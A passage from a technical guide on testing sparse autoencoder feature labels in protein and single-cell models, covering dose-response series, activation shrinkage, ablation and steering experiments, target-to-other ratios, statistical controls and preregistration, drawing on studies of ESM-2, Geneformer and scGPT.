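If the two doses have a correlation of r, the variance of each estimated slope is 1/(1 − r²) times what it would be if they were uncorrelated. At r = 0.9 the factor is 5.3, so 100 kinases give about as precise an estimate of each slope as 19 kinases with uncorrelated doses.

Choosing inputs on which the two doses, conservation and ATP affinity, diverge is more efficient. Swapping the catalytic aspartate for asparagine replaces one of the most conserved residues in the family but should have little effect on ATP binding, because the aspartate helps transfer the phosphate. A bulky residue at a variable position in the pocket can block ATP while barely changing the conservation score. If the feature tracks conservation, its activation should fall for the first mutant and hold steady for the second. If it tracks affinity, the reverse should happen. When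 the inputs include equal numbers of unmutated kinases, each kind of single mutant, and double mutants, the correlation between the doses is close to zero. The biologist should confirm the affinities in the laboratory or from published measurements, since a mutation may not have the effect she expects.

Conservation is a serious alternative explanation in real data too. Hou and colleagues note that ordinary conservation scores predict a residue's importance at least as well as their best single feature. The correlations they found therefore don't show that a feature measures anything more specific than conservation. They argue that features still have an advantage, because a conservation score can't be split into separate reasons such as stability and binding.

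### How the SAE changes the curve

Rescaling a feature so that its maximum is 1, as Simon and Zou did, makes its scale depend on the sample. If one odd protein reaches 10 and no other exceeds 5, every other protein is rescaled to 0.5 or below and fails a cut-off of 0.6. An activation of 0.8 in one feature also isn't equivalent to 0.8 in another. Rescaling changes L, H and m but not T, K or n, so the biologist can compare the doses at which two features respond, but not the heights of their curves.

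An SAE with a sparsity penalty also makes activations too small. For a single feature with a decoder vector of length 1 and a true strength of g, training minimises

(g − z)² + λz

and the minimum is at z = g − λ/2, or at zero if g is smaller than λ/2. When the loss averages the squared error over the D numbers in the vector, the result is g − λD/2, a formula that *Automatically Identifying Local and Global Circuits with Linear Computation Graphs* (2024) credits to Wright and Sharkey. With λ = 0.4 in the first version, strengths of 0.1, 0.3, 0.6 and 1.0 become activations of 0, 0.1, 0.4 and 0.8. A straight line now has a flat stretch at the bottom, which a biologist could mistake for a biological threshold. The ratio between the strengths of 1.0 and 0.3 has grown from 3.3 to 8.

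*Scaling and evaluating sparse autoencoders* (2024) introduced a way to measure this shrinkage in a trained SAE. The method keeps the decoder and the set of active features fixed, then finds the activations that give the best reconstruction. These were larger on average than the original activations for SAEs with a penalty, but not for TopK SAEs. Bal (2026), in *From Geometric Recovery to Causal Validation*, repeated the test on a toy model that represents 32 known properties in eight dimensions. Refitting raised the activations by 22.5% under the penalty and lowered them by only 0.05% under TopK. The amount of shrinkage depends on λ, so a lab should run the refit on its own SAE and plot the curve with both the original and refitted activations. *Improving Dictionary Learning with Gated Sparse Autoencoders* (2024) instead changes the SAE's design so that the penalty mainly affects whether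 a feature is active and has much less effect on its estimated strength.

*The SuperActivator Mechanism* (2025) argues that the most reliable signals of a concept are in the highest activations, and that the penalty may also narrow the gap between those and moderate ones. Subtracting λ/2 from every activation would not change that gap, so if the narrowing is real, it must have some other cause in training.

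TopK avoids shrinkage but can produce a false step in activation. Suppose k = 2 and the kinase feature's score of 3 is the second largest. If a mutation raises another feature's score from 2 to 4, the kinase feature's activation drops from 3 to 0, although its own score hasn't changed. Plotting the scores before TopK selection would reveal this. In Bal's toy model, a poorly trained TopK SAE had a decoder direction closely matching each of 22 properties. For 17 of them, the matching feature never fired when the property was present, partly because its score wasn't among the k largest. In a well-trained SAE, this happened for two of the 22.

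Both kinds of SAE can also split a continuous variable among many features, each active over only part of the range. In *When Models Manipulate Manifolds*, ten features cover the range of character counts. Each rises and then falls as the count grows, and two are active for most counts. A straight line fitted to one of them over the whole range could have a slope near zero, even though its activation depends closely on the count. *Understanding sparse autoencoder scaling in the presence of feature manifolds* (2025) found that splitting a variable this way can slightly lower an SAE's training loss. If a dose series stops before the peak, such a feature would look as if it saturates. The biologist should therefore extend the series as far as she can, fit a hump as a fourth curve, and check whether neighbouring features take over at higher doses.

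### Graded and context-restricted features in Boltz-1

Jedryszek and Crook sorted the 17 features that passed their odd-one-out test by how closely each feature's activation correlates with whether the residue is the amino acid it fires on most often. Seven features are "graded", with correlations of 0.53 to 0.98. They fire strongly on their amino acid in some contexts and weakly on many other copies of it. The other ten are "context-restricted", with correlations of 0.02 to 0.18. Even at a cut-off of 0.3 of their maximum activation, they fire on no more than 18% of the copies of their amino acid.

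Tests supported the context named in the description for nine of the ten context-restricted features, but for only two of the six graded features whose descriptions named a testable context. Those two, the glycine and isolated-cysteine features, barely passed, so none of the graded features has a strongly supported context. Jedryszek and Crook noticed the two groups in the same 17 features they used to compare them, so the difference needs checking on new features.

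A graded feature can get too narrow a label. The tyrosine feature, which had too few firings for a fair test of its context claim, is described as firing on tyrosines at boundaries between structured and disordered regions. At a cut-off of 0.6 it fires on 4.4% of all tyrosines, which looks selective, but at 0.3 it fires on 75% of them. Lowering the cut-off requires no new data and can show that a supposedly specific feature responds to an amino acid almost everywhere it occurs.

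A feature's weak activations can indicate something different from its strong ones. At 0.15 of their maximum, a leucine feature and a glutamine feature each fire on half the copies of their amino acid. But 67% of the leucine feature's firings at that level are on leucine, while only 8% of the glutamine feature's are on glutamine. A curve drawn only from glutamines would not show this, so the series should include other residues.

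The horizontal axis in this study shows only whether the residue is a given amino acid, so "graded" doesn't refer to a measured dose. The graded features respond to something that differs between copies of the same amino acid, and the study doesn't establish what.

### Predicting a protein's peak activation

Simon and Zou's test of language-model descriptions is closer to a dose-response test, because Claude had to predict how strongly each protein would activate a feature. They divided peak activation into ten equal bins and sampled two proteins from each of the lower nine bins and ten from the top bin, plus ten proteins with no activation. The median correlation between predicted and actual peaks was 0.72.

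This result doesn't establish that the descriptions capture strength, because a description that captured only presence could score about as well. In a set with the same mix of proteins, each in the middle of its bin, a predictor that separates only active from inactive proteins, and gives every active protein the same value, has a correlation of 0.71. A predictor that distinguishes only peaks above 0.5 from those below reaches 0.92. Testing whether the descriptions predict strength as well as presence would require calculating the correlation among active proteins alone.

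The spread of the sample matters for the same reason. Predictions might vary half as much in a set of only kinases. If they did, and the errors stayed the same size, a correlation of 0.72 would fall to 0.46. Jedryszek and Crook found a similar dependence in their context-restricted features. A rule based only on the preferred amino acid had a median correlation with activation of 0.08 on random stretches of protein, but 0.47 when half of the stretches were those that activated the feature most. A correlation is therefore hard to interpret unless researchers report how they chose the inputs.

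### Melting temperature and fitness

Several studies compare features with doses measured in the laboratory. Murakami, Hashidate and Matsunaga (2026), in *Mechanistic interpretability of fine-tuned protein language models for nanobody thermostability prediction*, used the melting temperatures of nanobodies, which are small antibody fragments, as the dose. They trained ESM-2 further to predict these temperatures, with 522 nanobodies for training, 95 for tuning and 147 for testing. They then trained an SAE on the resulting model and fitted a weighted sum of the SAE's features to the temperatures.

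The features with the largest positive and negative weights followed melting temperature closely, one rising and the other falling. In an SAE for the original ESM-2, the corresponding features showed no clear relationship. This supports the dose interpretation only for a model trained on the temperatures themselves. The original ESM-2's features did predict temperature when combined, with a rank correlation of 0.74 on the test set compared with 0.79 after the extra training, so the information was present but spread over many features.

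Murakami and colleagues also simulated how nine mutations would change the folding energy. The direction of the change agreed with the SAE-based prediction in eight cases, which would happen about 2% of the time if each were an independent coin toss. The sizes agreed much less. One mutation had a simulated destabilising change of 1.4 kcal/mol and a predicted drop of 17.6 °C. Another, in a different nanobody, had a larger simulated change of 2.1 kcal/mol but a predicted drop of only 0.75 °C. The features are therefore more useful for choosing which mutations to try than for predicting how much each would help.

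Adams and colleagues used a far larger dataset of melting temperatures, covering 48,000 proteins from 13 species. They grouped proteins with at least 25% sequence identity and kept each group on one side of the split between training and test data, which makes it harder to succeed by recognising related proteins. Many of the most heavily weighted features simply detected amino acids. In layer 24, the top positive features responded to arginine, tyrosine and leucine, and the top negative ones to glutamine, aspartate and threonine. A glutamine feature's activation can fall smoothly as melting temperature rises because heat-stable proteins tend to contain less glutamine, so labelling it "thermal instability" would be a mistake. In layer 8, the top positive feature responded mainly to hydrophobic residues in the protein's core, which have a more direct role in stability.

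Hou and colleagues selected features for stability using mutation experiments on 412 protein domains. They held out 127 domains with less than 30% sequence identity to the others. On the held-out domains, predictions from the selected features had a median rank correlation of 0.61 with measured stability, compared with 0.43 for the unmodified ESM-2 on the whole dataset. This is good evidence that the selection generalises to new proteins, but the predictions used 1,404 features together, so the result doesn't support claims about how any one feature's activation changes with stability.

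*Sparse Autoencoders for Low-N Protein Function Prediction and Design* (Tsui, Talreja and Aghazadeh, 2025) tests how well weighted sums of SAE features predict fitness, meaning how well a mutant performs in an assay. The researchers used six assays on five proteins, trained each predictor on 8 to 384 mutants, and split the data in five ways. In some splits they held out particular mutations or positions, and in another they trained on mutants with few changes and tested on those with more. SAE features did better than ESM-2's own representations in 58% of comparisons. For green fluorescent protein, with a random tenth of the mutants held out, the rank correlation between predicted and measured fitness rose from 0.26 with eight training mutants to 0.67 with 384.

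In their hardest split for a dose reading, they trained only on mutants less fit than the natural protein and tested on fitter ones. Neither the SAE features nor ESM-2 generalised well. A relationship that holds at low doses may therefore fail at higher ones, so a biologist who wants to design a better enzyme needs some test inputs from the upper end of the range.

### Other explanations of a rising curve

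Most of these studies report rank correlations, which measure only whether activation and dose increase together. A line and a Hill curve both have a rank correlation of 1 if the data contain no noise. A rank correlation therefore can't show that doubling the dose doubles the activation, or that the activation levels off.

A clean curve on kinases also doesn't show how the feature behaves on other proteins. A feature might follow ATP affinity closely across kinase mutants and fire just as strongly on HSP90. "ATP affinity" would then describe it better than any label that mentions kinases. Running the same series in a second protein family would test this and take little extra work if affinities for that family are already available.

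Even if activation follows the right dose in every family, the model may not use the feature to make its predictions. *Mechanistic Interpretability of Antibody Language Models Using SAEs* (Haque, Turnbull and colleagues, 2025) found TopK features that correlated strongly with known antibody properties, but a high correlation did not guarantee that changing a feature would control the sequences the model generated. A dose-response series varies the input and only observes the feature. Testing whether the model uses the feature requires changing the feature itself and measuring the model's output.

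## Measuring what ablating a feature changes

A biologist can find out whether a model uses a feature by removing the feature's contribution inside the model and measuring how the output changes. The input stays the same, so the edit must have caused any difference. Adding more of the feature instead is called steering.

### Three ablations and their reverse

An SAE rarely reconstructs the model's vector exactly, so the full vector includes an error e:

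x = b + z₁d₁ + z₂d₂ + … + zₙdₙ + e

To ablate feature i, a researcher adds an edit Δ to x at each position. There are three common choices:

zero-ablation: Δ = −zᵢdᵢ

mean-ablation: Δ = (mᵢ − zᵢ)dᵢ

resample-ablation: Δ = (zᵢ′ − zᵢ)dᵢ

Here mᵢ is the feature's average activation over a reference set, and zᵢ′ is its activation on another input drawn at random. In the toy SAE described earlier, x = (4, 5) and the only active feature has an activation of 5 and the direction (0.6, 0.8). Zero-ablation changes x to (1, 1). If the feature's average activation is 2, mean-ablation changes x to (2.2, 2.6). A resampled activation of 4 gives (3.4, 4.2).

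Zero-ablation suits a feature that is usually inactive, because zero is then a normal value. If a feature is active on nearly every input, setting it to zero can produce a vector unlike any the model normally computes, and the output may change for that reason alone. Mean-ablation avoids this, but it also slightly activates the feature on inputs where it was inactive. Resample-ablation uses only values that occur in practice, but it requires repeating the test with many draws.

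Steering usually sets the feature's activation to a chosen value c, so Δ = (c − zᵢ)dᵢ. Unlike zero-ablation, steering can have an effect even when the feature is inactive.

Ablating and steering the same feature can give different results. Bal found that his toy model represents five pairs of properties as opposite directions. A feature pointing along one direction never fires when the opposite property is present, so ablating it then changes nothing. But steering it by a negative amount still produces the opposite property. An ablation effect of zero therefore doesn't prove that a direction has no influence on the output.

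All these edits keep the error e. Some researchers instead replace the whole vector with the edited reconstruction, which drops e. They then need to compare the result with what they get from the unedited reconstruction, or the measured change will include the effect of losing e.

### The target-to-other ratio

A model gives each possible output a score, called a logit, and converts the scores into probabilities. The usual measure of an ablation's effect on an output y is the change in its log-probability:

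ΔL(y) = log p(y after the edit) − log p(y before the edit)

A change of −0.69 halves the probability. Logits alone can mislead, because adding 1 to all of them changes no probability.

*What Do Sparse Autoencoder Feature Discovery Scores Identify?* (Guo, Li and Chen, 2026) gives an example from the language model Gemma-2-9B. After the words "In Turkey, people commonly speak", the model gives "Turkish" a probability of 0.349. A statistical method had ranked features by how closely their activations were associated with the model's answers. Ablating the top-ranked feature barely changed the probability. Ablating the 23rd raised it to 0.403, a log-probability change of +0.14, although that edit was a quarter the size. Guo, Li and Chen chose this example after seeing their results, so it shows that this can happen, but not how often.

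To test a label, a researcher has to compare the outputs it names with the rest. If T is the average change over the named outputs and O is the average change over all others, the target-to-other ratio is

R = |T| / |O|

A ratio of 1 means that the ablation affects both groups equally. Some papers call this ratio "specificity", but it is unrelated to the share of non-cases on which a feature does not activate.

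### Why an effect alone rules out little

Nearly every ablation of an active feature changes something. In *Causal Circuit Tracing Reveals Distinct Computational Architectures in Single-Cell Foundation Models*, Kendiukhov (2026) ablated 120 well-annotated Geneformer features one at a time and counted the features in later layers that changed by more than half a standard deviation. The counts ranged from 79 to 8,028, with the highest for a feature labelled "Golgi organization". Some of these changes may come from the TopK rule, since a small shift in scores can switch a later feature off completely. Because effects are so common, a prediction that ablating a feature will have some effect would hold under almost any label.

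The direction of an effect also needs careful wording. About 80% of the changes were decreases, and the study calls these links "inhibitory". But if removing one feature lowers another, the first was supporting the second, which is the opposite of inhibition in biology.

Under most readings of the kinase label, removing the feature should make the model worse at predicting some residues in kinases. The readings differ in which residues are affected and by how much. Suppose a biologist hides one residue at a time in 50 tyrosine kinases and ablates the feature at all positions. She predicts that the log-probability of the catalytic-loop histidine will fall by at least 0.7 on average, which roughly halves its probability, and that the average fall for the correct residues elsewhere in the domain will be below 0.1. Equal falls throughout the domain would count against her prediction and support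 the whole-fold reading.

The prediction still doesn't exclude the ATP-pocket reading. If 20 pocket residues each fell by 0.7 and the remaining 229 did not change, the average fall outside the histidine would be 20 × 0.7 / 249 = 0.06. The biologist should therefore set a separate limit for the pocket residues instead of averaging them with the others. She should also run the same ablation on HSP90, which has an ATP pocket but no kinase fold.

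These predictions depend on an assumption about how the model uses the feature, because where a feature fires doesn't by itself imply anything about the output. A feature could fire only on the histidine but mainly help the model predict the arginine next to it. The ablation result would then contradict the biologist's prediction even though the histidine reading is correct.

### Fifty features in Geneformer

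Kendiukhov measured target-to-other ratios for 50 richly annotated features in layer 11 of Geneformer, using 200 cells for each. He set one feature at a time to zero, ran the remaining six layers and recorded the change in the output logits. The targets were the positions of genes in the feature's annotated gene set, and the others were all remaining gene positions.

The median ratio was 2.36 and the mean was 8.98. Thirty features had a ratio above 2, six had a ratio above 10, and the highest was 114.5. The table shows four of the ten highest, with the difference T − O added for comparison.

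| Feature and label | T | O | Ratio | T − O |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| F2035, negative regulation of cell differentiation | −0.208 | +0.002 | 114.5 | −0.210 |
| F3692, disposal of misfolded proteins | −0.129 | −0.001 | 108.1 | −0.128 |
| F4516, mitotic spindle microtubules | +0.672 | +0.063 | 10.6 | +0.609 |
| F1023, mitotic spindle microtubules | −2.799 | −0.367 | 7.6 | −2.432 |

F2035 has the highest ratio because its O is almost zero, not because its effect on the targets is large. With an O of 0.010 instead of about 0.002, its ratio would be 21. F1023 changes its targets 13 times as much as F2035 does, but it also changes other genes by more than F2035 changes its own targets. A researcher who wants a strong effect on the labelled genes would choose F1023, and one who wants few side effects would choose F2035, but neither could decide from the ratio alone.

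F4516 and F1023 have the same label, but ablating one raises the logits at the spindle genes and ablating the other lowers them. The ratio doesn't show this difference, which would matter to a biologist, because it uses absolute values.

A near-zero O can also result from cancellation. Suppose ablation changes four other genes by +0.300, −0.300, +0.200 and −0.196. Their average change is 0.001, so a target change of 0.2 gives a ratio of 200, which makes the ablation look extremely selective. The average of their absolute values is 0.249, which gives a ratio of 0.8 and makes the same ablation look not selective at all. Averaging absolute changes in both groups avoids this problem, as long as the researcher reports the signs separately.

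Very high ratios also distort the mean. F2035 and F3692 together contribute half of the mean ratio of 8.98, which would be 4.7 without them. Kendiukhov also points out that the average target change across all features, −0.116, is 23 times the average change elsewhere, −0.005. But F1023 alone accounts for nearly half of the average target change. Its O of −0.367 alone would make the average change elsewhere −0.007, so the other 49 features' changes must sum to a positive number, partly cancelling it. The median ratio of 2.36 is the most reliable of these summaries.

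Even a ratio of 2.36 partly reflects how the features were labelled. Each label came from gene sets that overlapped with the 20 genes on which the feature was most active. Zero-ablation makes its largest edits where the feature is most active, and an edit usually affects the output at its own position most directly. Labelled genes would therefore tend to change more than others even if the label described only where the feature fires. A fairer test would compare labelled and unlabelled genes with the same activation. If labelled genes still changed more, something other than the size of the edit would have to explain the difference.

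### The scGPT result

The same test on 50 features in layer 7 of scGPT gave a median ratio of 0.98 and a mean of 1.02, with no feature above 2. The ablations changed labelled and unlabelled genes about equally.

Kendiukhov suspects the inputs are the cause. scGPT receives an expression value for each gene, but he had not kept the original values when he recorded the model's activity, so he set them all to 1. No real cell expresses every gene equally, so the features may have behaved differently on these artificial cells than on the real cells used to label them.

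Alternatively, the labels may describe where scGPT's features fire but not what the model does with them. Repeating the test with the real expression values would help distinguish between the two explanations. Weak features are a less likely cause, because in the circuit-tracing study the average link from an ablated scGPT feature to a later one was stronger than in Geneformer. An experimenter who checked only whether ablation had an effect might have counted scGPT as a success.

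### Controls for an ablation

The first control is a set of random features matched for activation size. The length of the edit is zᵢ‖dᵢ‖, and a longer edit will often change the output more, whatever the feature represents. A researcher can pick 200 other features with edits of similar length on the same inputs, ablate each one, and compute its effect on the outputs named by the label under test. If ten of the 200 have an effect at least as large as the labeled feature's, a random matched feature would do as well about 5% of the time.

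Comparing a feature with its near neighbours is a harder test of its label. Simon and Zou's three kinase features fire on different parts of the same region. If ablating each of them lowers the log-probability of the catalytic-loop histidine by the same amount, the result can't support labelling only one of them "catalytic loop".

Ablating a feature may also have little effect because a neighbouring feature carries the same information. Suppose ablating either of two features alone lowers the log-probability by 0.1, but ablating both lowers it by 1.5. Each feature matters, but the other can replace it. Kendiukhov ablated features only one at a time and lists this as a limitation.

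The third control is a confidence interval over inputs. The researcher draws a new sample of cells or proteins from the original set, with replacement, recomputes the effect, and repeats this a few thousand times. For proteins, she should resample whole sequences, not single residues. If the standard error of O for F2035 were 0.002, the 95% interval for O would run from about −0.002 to 0.006. That interval includes zero, so the ratio could be anything above about 36. The interval for the difference T − O stays bounded because it doesn't involve dividing by a number near zero.

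### Why recorded activations don't determine the effect of an ablation

Many researchers choose features by how closely their activations follow an output across natural inputs, then assume that ablating those features will change the output. Guo and colleagues proved that this relationship between activations and output does not in general determine the effect of ablation.

In the simplest case, a researcher has recorded two vectors, (1, 0) with an output of 2 and (3, 0) with an output of 4. Two rules fit these records:

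output = 1 + x₁

output = 1 + x₁ + 5x₂

If an ablation subtracts 1 from x₂, the output stays the same under the first rule and falls by 5 under the second. Replacing the 5 with any other number, positive or negative, gives another rule that fits the records. The records therefore don't determine the size or sign of the ablation's effect.

The general proof has the same form. Let F be the function from the model's vector to its output, and let x₁ now stand for one recorded vector. Choose a direction ζ (zeta) that is perpendicular to every difference between recorded vectors, and define

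G(x) = F(x) + ζ · (x − x₁)

The added term is zero on every recorded vector, so F and G produce identical data, but their effects differ by ζ · Δ for an edit Δ. We can choose ζ to make the average effect any number, unless the average edit is a combination of the recorded differences. Correlations, significance tests and regression coefficients can't distinguish F from G, because they are calculated from the same data. As in Goodman's puzzle about emeralds, the rival rules differ only on cases that nobody has observed.

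More data helps only if it varies in new directions. Guo and colleagues divided their prompts into groups with the same task, answer and length. No group in their evaluation had more than eleven prompts, so the recorded differences covered at most ten dimensions, and nearly all of a typical steering edit lay outside them. The theorem also assumes that the researcher has no other information that would rule out functions like G, but anyone who can run the model has such information.

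### Predicting effects from gradients

The gradient ∇F lists how much the output changes for a small change in each number of the vector. Multiplying it by the edit gives a prediction:

predicted effect = Δ · ∇F

If a feature's activation is 5 and the output rises by 0.03 per unit along its decoder direction, zero-ablation should lower the output by about 0.15. One backward pass gives the gradient for all features.

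Guo and colleagues compared the gradient's prediction with that of a linear probe, a regression of the output on a feature's score across natural prompts. They used GPT-2, two Gemma 2 models and Llama 3.1, with tasks such as naming capitals and subtracting numbers. In a comparison they specified in advance, the gradient predicted the correct sign for 91% to 97% of ablations that had any effect, depending on the model, compared with 17% to 35% for the probe.

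The probe's rates are below 50% partly because predictions of zero count as misses. The probe read only the last position of each prompt, so it predicted no effect for a feature that fired only at earlier positions. On three of the four models, it predicted little or no change for about 30% to 37% of the features tested, where the gradient predicted a noticeable one. The gap in sign prediction is therefore partly due to this particular probe. Probes that averaged over positions avoided most of these misses but still overestimated the effects overall.

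A regression overestimates effects because features vary together. Suppose two numbers in the vector are always equal and the output depends only on the second. Regressing the output on the first number gives a perfect fit with a slope of 1, but editing that number doesn't change the output. In a protein model, the first number could be a feature for the catalytic-loop histidine and the second a feature for the kinase fold. Across natural proteins, the histidine feature would appear to control every output that actually depends on the fold.

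Gradients accurately predict an edit's effect only when the edit is small enough. When Guo and colleagues steered features by up to their largest observed activation, the gradient gave the correct sign of the effect for at least 93% of features. At five times that size, the gradient's error exceeded half the predicted effect for most features. A biologist can use gradients to screen thousands of features with little compute, but she should run the full ablation on any feature she plans to make a claim about.

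### Steering glycine in a collagen-like sequence

Collagen has a glycine at every third position. Simon and Zou found three ESM-2 features that fire on glycines in this kind of repeat and tested them by steering. Their test sequence was methionine, glycine, two prolines, a hidden residue and two more prolines. The hidden residue comes three places after the glycine, where a collagen-like pattern would have its next glycine.

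They raised each feature's activation at the visible glycine only and kept the SAE's error term in the vector. The predicted probability of glycine increased both at that position and at the hidden one, which they had not edited. In longer repeats, the effect continued through several more repeats, weakening with distance.

The controls were three features that detect glycine in general, with F1 scores of 0.995, 0.990 and 0.86. Steering them affected the prediction only at the edited position. They are good controls because they test whether the periodic features also simply detect glycine. If so, steering the periodic features should have affected the prediction only at the edited position too.

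The result doesn't distinguish "glycine every third residue" from "collagen-like region", because both lead to the same prediction for this sequence. Moving the hidden residue to two or four places after the glycine would help distinguish them, since the first label implies no increase there. The biologist could also replace the prolines, which are common in collagen and may already lead the model to predict a collagen-like sequence. Simon and Zou chose glycine because the outcome is easy to measure, and they caution that steering more complex properties remains difficult.

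### Ablation and predicted contacts

ESM-2 can also predict a contact map, which gives the probability that each pair of residues is close together in the folded protein. *Interpreting Latent Protein Language Model Features with Geometric Annotations* uses these maps to test labels that describe a protein's shape. Feature 373 fires where residues that are close together in the fold tend to be a certain distance apart along the chain. The researchers ablated it at 11 strengths, from no change to complete removal, in the 20 proteins that activated it most. The matching property of the contact map changed roughly in proportion to the ablation strength.

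A steady relationship of this kind is better evidence than a single before-and-after comparison, because an accidental disturbance would be less likely to grow with the size of the edit. But the direction of the effect is unclear: the main text describes a fall in predicted contacts between residues at intermediate distances along the chain, while a figure caption describes a rise. Until this is resolved, the result can't count as a success for a reading that predicts fewer contacts.

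The researchers then ablated 200 features across 947 proteins and compared each with control features that fire about equally often. They report that a significant proportion of the 200 features shifted the property named in their geometric description by more than the controls did, though they call the experiments preliminary. Matching on how often features fire doesn't ensure that the edits are the same size, so some of the difference could come from stronger activations.

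### Turning down genes in real cells

If ablating a feature strongly changes the outputs you would expect from its label, the model uses that feature to produce them. The label could still be wrong, because another label may fit the same outputs. Ablation also can't show that real cells work the way the model does. Testing that requires an experiment on cells.

Kendiukhov's knockdown test used such experiments on a line of human leukaemia cells. He chose 100 of the genes whose activity biologists had reduced, including 48 transcription factors with known targets in the TRRUST database. For each gene, he ran 20 altered cells through Geneformer and compared the layer-11 features with those from unaltered cells.

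Turning down the gene changed at least one feature in 92 of the 100 cases. This shows only that the model's activity differs when the cell's gene activity differs. Kendiukhov also applied a stricter test, which required the changed features to have the transcription factor's known targets among their top genes. Only 3 of the 48 factors (6%) passed, below his success criterion of 30%.

The increase from three passing factors to five with an SAE trained on several tissues is probably not a real gain. The five included none of the original three (MAX, PHB2 and SRF). If the features encoded these relationships reliably, at least some factors should have passed both times.

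The circuit-tracing study made a related comparison of the model's behaviour with gene knockdowns. The predicted directions of change were correct 56.4% of the time, only slightly better than the 50% expected from guessing. Both results suggest that Geneformer mostly represents which genes are active together and contains little information about which genes control others.

The test could still have missed some regulation that the model does represent. TRRUST lists only a fraction of the true targets, and each knockdown changed only 2.5 features on average. With 20 top genes per feature, only about 50 genes could match, so a factor with few recorded targets could easily fail. Kendiukhov concludes that the limitation lies in Geneformer itself, but the SAE trained on more tissues rules out only one other explanation, a lack of variety in the SAE's training data. Repeating the analysis on factors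 with many well-established targets, and using each feature's full gene list instead of the top 20, would show how much of the low rate comes from the test.

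## Fixing thresholds and predictions before the test

Kendiukhov counted three specific transcription factors out of 48 as a failure because his success criterion was 30%. Without that criterion, someone could have reported the same result as the discovery of three factors whose regulation Geneformer represents. A researcher who sets the criterion after seeing the data can usually find a way to make a label fit.

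### Five choices that can rescue a label

Suppose a biologist tests the label "binds kinase active site" on existing data. She has to choose:

- an activation cut-off, say one of the five that Simon and Zou used;
- a unit of counting, either the residue or the domain;
- a database concept to stand for the label, such as "kinase domain", "ATP binding site", "active site" or "proton acceptor";
- a type of ablation (zero, mean or resample);
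- an outcome measure, such as the target-to-other ratio, the difference between the two effects, or the change in log-probability at the target alone.

These options allow 5 × 2 × 4 × 3 × 3 = 360 analyses. If each one independently had a 5% chance of supporting a worthless label, then after trying 14, she would more likely than not have at least one that supported it. The analyses overlap, so the real risk grows more slowly, but it still grows with each analysis she tries.

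The choice of threshold can change a result considerably. In Jedryszek and Crook's odd-one-out test, 17 of the 141 features reached the required 50% accuracy. Their code also stores a weaker criterion, that the judge did significantly better than guessing, which 61 features meet. Both criteria are defensible, so a researcher could have justified whichever number they wanted.

This can mislead the biologist even if she is honest. *Preregistration for Experiments with AI Agents* (2026) traces the idea to psychology, where Andrew Gelman and Eric Loken described a "garden of forking paths". Even when a researcher runs only one analysis, her result is partly a product of selection if different data would have led her to choose a different analysis.

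### The best of 4.4 million pairs

Simon and Zou scored every pair of a feature and a concept at five cut-offs (0, 0.15, 0.5, 0.6 and 0.8 of the feature's maximum activation) and kept the best F1. With 10,240 features and 433 concepts, each layer has about 4.4 million pairs and 22 million F1 scores. They had also trained 20 SAEs per layer with different settings and kept the one whose features matched the concepts best.

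A small example shows how impressive the best of many meaningless comparisons can look. Take 20 proteins, a concept that applies to ten of them, and a feature that fires on ten at random. There are 184,756 ways to choose ten proteins from 20, so the probability that the feature hits eight or more of the concept's ten is

(45 × 45 + 10 × 10 + 1) / 184,756 = 0.0115

where the three terms count the ways to hit eight, nine and ten. With eight hits, precision and sensitivity are both 0.8, and so is F1. A researcher who tests one concept will rarely see such a score by luck. One who compares the feature with 433 unrelated concepts should expect about five, and has a 99% chance of at least one. Among 4.4 million such pairs, about 51,000 would reach 0.8 and 24 would be perfect.

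On 20 new proteins, only about 590 of the 51,000 pairs would score 0.8 or above, and probably none of the 24 perfect pairs would be perfect again. This is why Simon and Zou required a pair to exceed 0.5 on both halves of their proteins. Each half has 25,000 proteins, far more than in the example, and a concept had to occur in more than ten domains or 1,500 residues, so a feature that fired at random would almost never exceed 0.5 even once. The SAEs for the shuffled ESM-2 support this, since none of their features matched a biological concept, although Simon and Zou gave the shuffled model only six settings per layer instead of 20.

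The held-out half therefore guards well against chance matches. It also corrects for choosing the best of five cut-offs, provided that the test half used the cut-off chosen on the other half, which Simon and Zou don't specify. But it can't correct an error that both halves share. Simon and Zou describe no step to keep related proteins on the same side of the split, so a feature that responds to one protein family will pass in both halves even if its label names a binding site. Counting recall by domain also favours the same features in both halves. The short label omits the cut-off, so a biologist who uses the feature at 0.15 may be relying on a match that held only at 0.8.

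### Interpretability scores that change with the pipeline

Scores for feature descriptions written by language models also depend on researchers' choices. To measure how much, van der Ben, Roch and colleagues (2026), in *Building Fast, Evaluating Slow*, scored about 250 features in SAEs for each of two language models, Pythia-160M and Apertus-8B. They varied the text corpus, the random draw of examples, the model that writes the description, and the wording of the description. They also compared three SAE designs.

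Their main measure of reliability is the intraclass correlation:

ICC = variance between features / (variance between features + variance within features)

The intraclass correlation coefficient (ICC) is near 1 if each feature gets about the same score in every run, and near 0 if one feature's scores vary between runs as much as scores vary between features. For detection scoring, the most stable of the four methods tested, the ICC was 0.82 for Pythia and 0.93 for Apertus when only the wording changed. When only the random draw of examples changed, it fell to 0.18 for Pythia and 0.07 for Apertus.

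Pythia's average detection score stayed between 0.655 and 0.688 across four corpora, but the average doesn't show how much the top-scoring features changed between random draws. For detection and two of the other methods, the ten best features on one draw overlapped with the ten best on another about as much as two random sets of ten from 250 features would, which is 0.4 features on average. For every method and both models, the pipeline choices together also accounted for more variance than the SAE's design did. For simulation scoring on Pythia, the random draw alone accounted for 59% of the variance and the design for less than 7%.

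Some of this variation is legitimate, because a feature may behave differently on computer code than on encyclopedia articles, but that can't explain disagreement between two draws from the same corpus. An ICC can also be low because the features have similar scores, which would make the ranking unstable without making any one score badly wrong. The study used one scoring model and one layer per language model, and it doesn't cover biological models. Still, a biologist who picks the highest-scoring feature from a single draw should expect it to score lower on the next. Van der Ben and colleagues recommend first repeating the evaluation on several draws, and treating the scores with caution if the ICC is below 0.5 or the overlap among top features is less than twice that expected by chance.

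Jedryszek and Crook found that a technical setting had an even larger effect. Their judge was at first limited to 16 tokens (word fragments) of output, and it scored 0.17 on 20 features that plainly detect amino acids, no better than guessing. With a limit of 512 tokens, it scored 0.97. If they hadn't included features with a known answer, they could have concluded that nothing in the SAE was interpretable.

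### Writing the prediction down first

Preregistration means recording the hypothesis, measure, threshold and analysis before seeing the outcome. Medicine adopted it early, and the registry ClinicalTrials.gov, launched in 2000, now has over half a million entries. *Preregistration for Experiments with AI Agents* cites evidence that preregistered studies report smaller effects and more null results. Less selective reporting could explain this, although researchers who preregister may also choose different questions.

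For a feature label, the procedure has five steps:

1. Name one reading and its strongest rival, meaning the rival that fits the existing evidence best and predicts something different.
2. Fix the measure, the cut-off, the unit of counting and the smallest effect that matters.
3. State which results count as a pass, a fail or inconclusive, and which controls have to work first.
4. Calculate the sample size.
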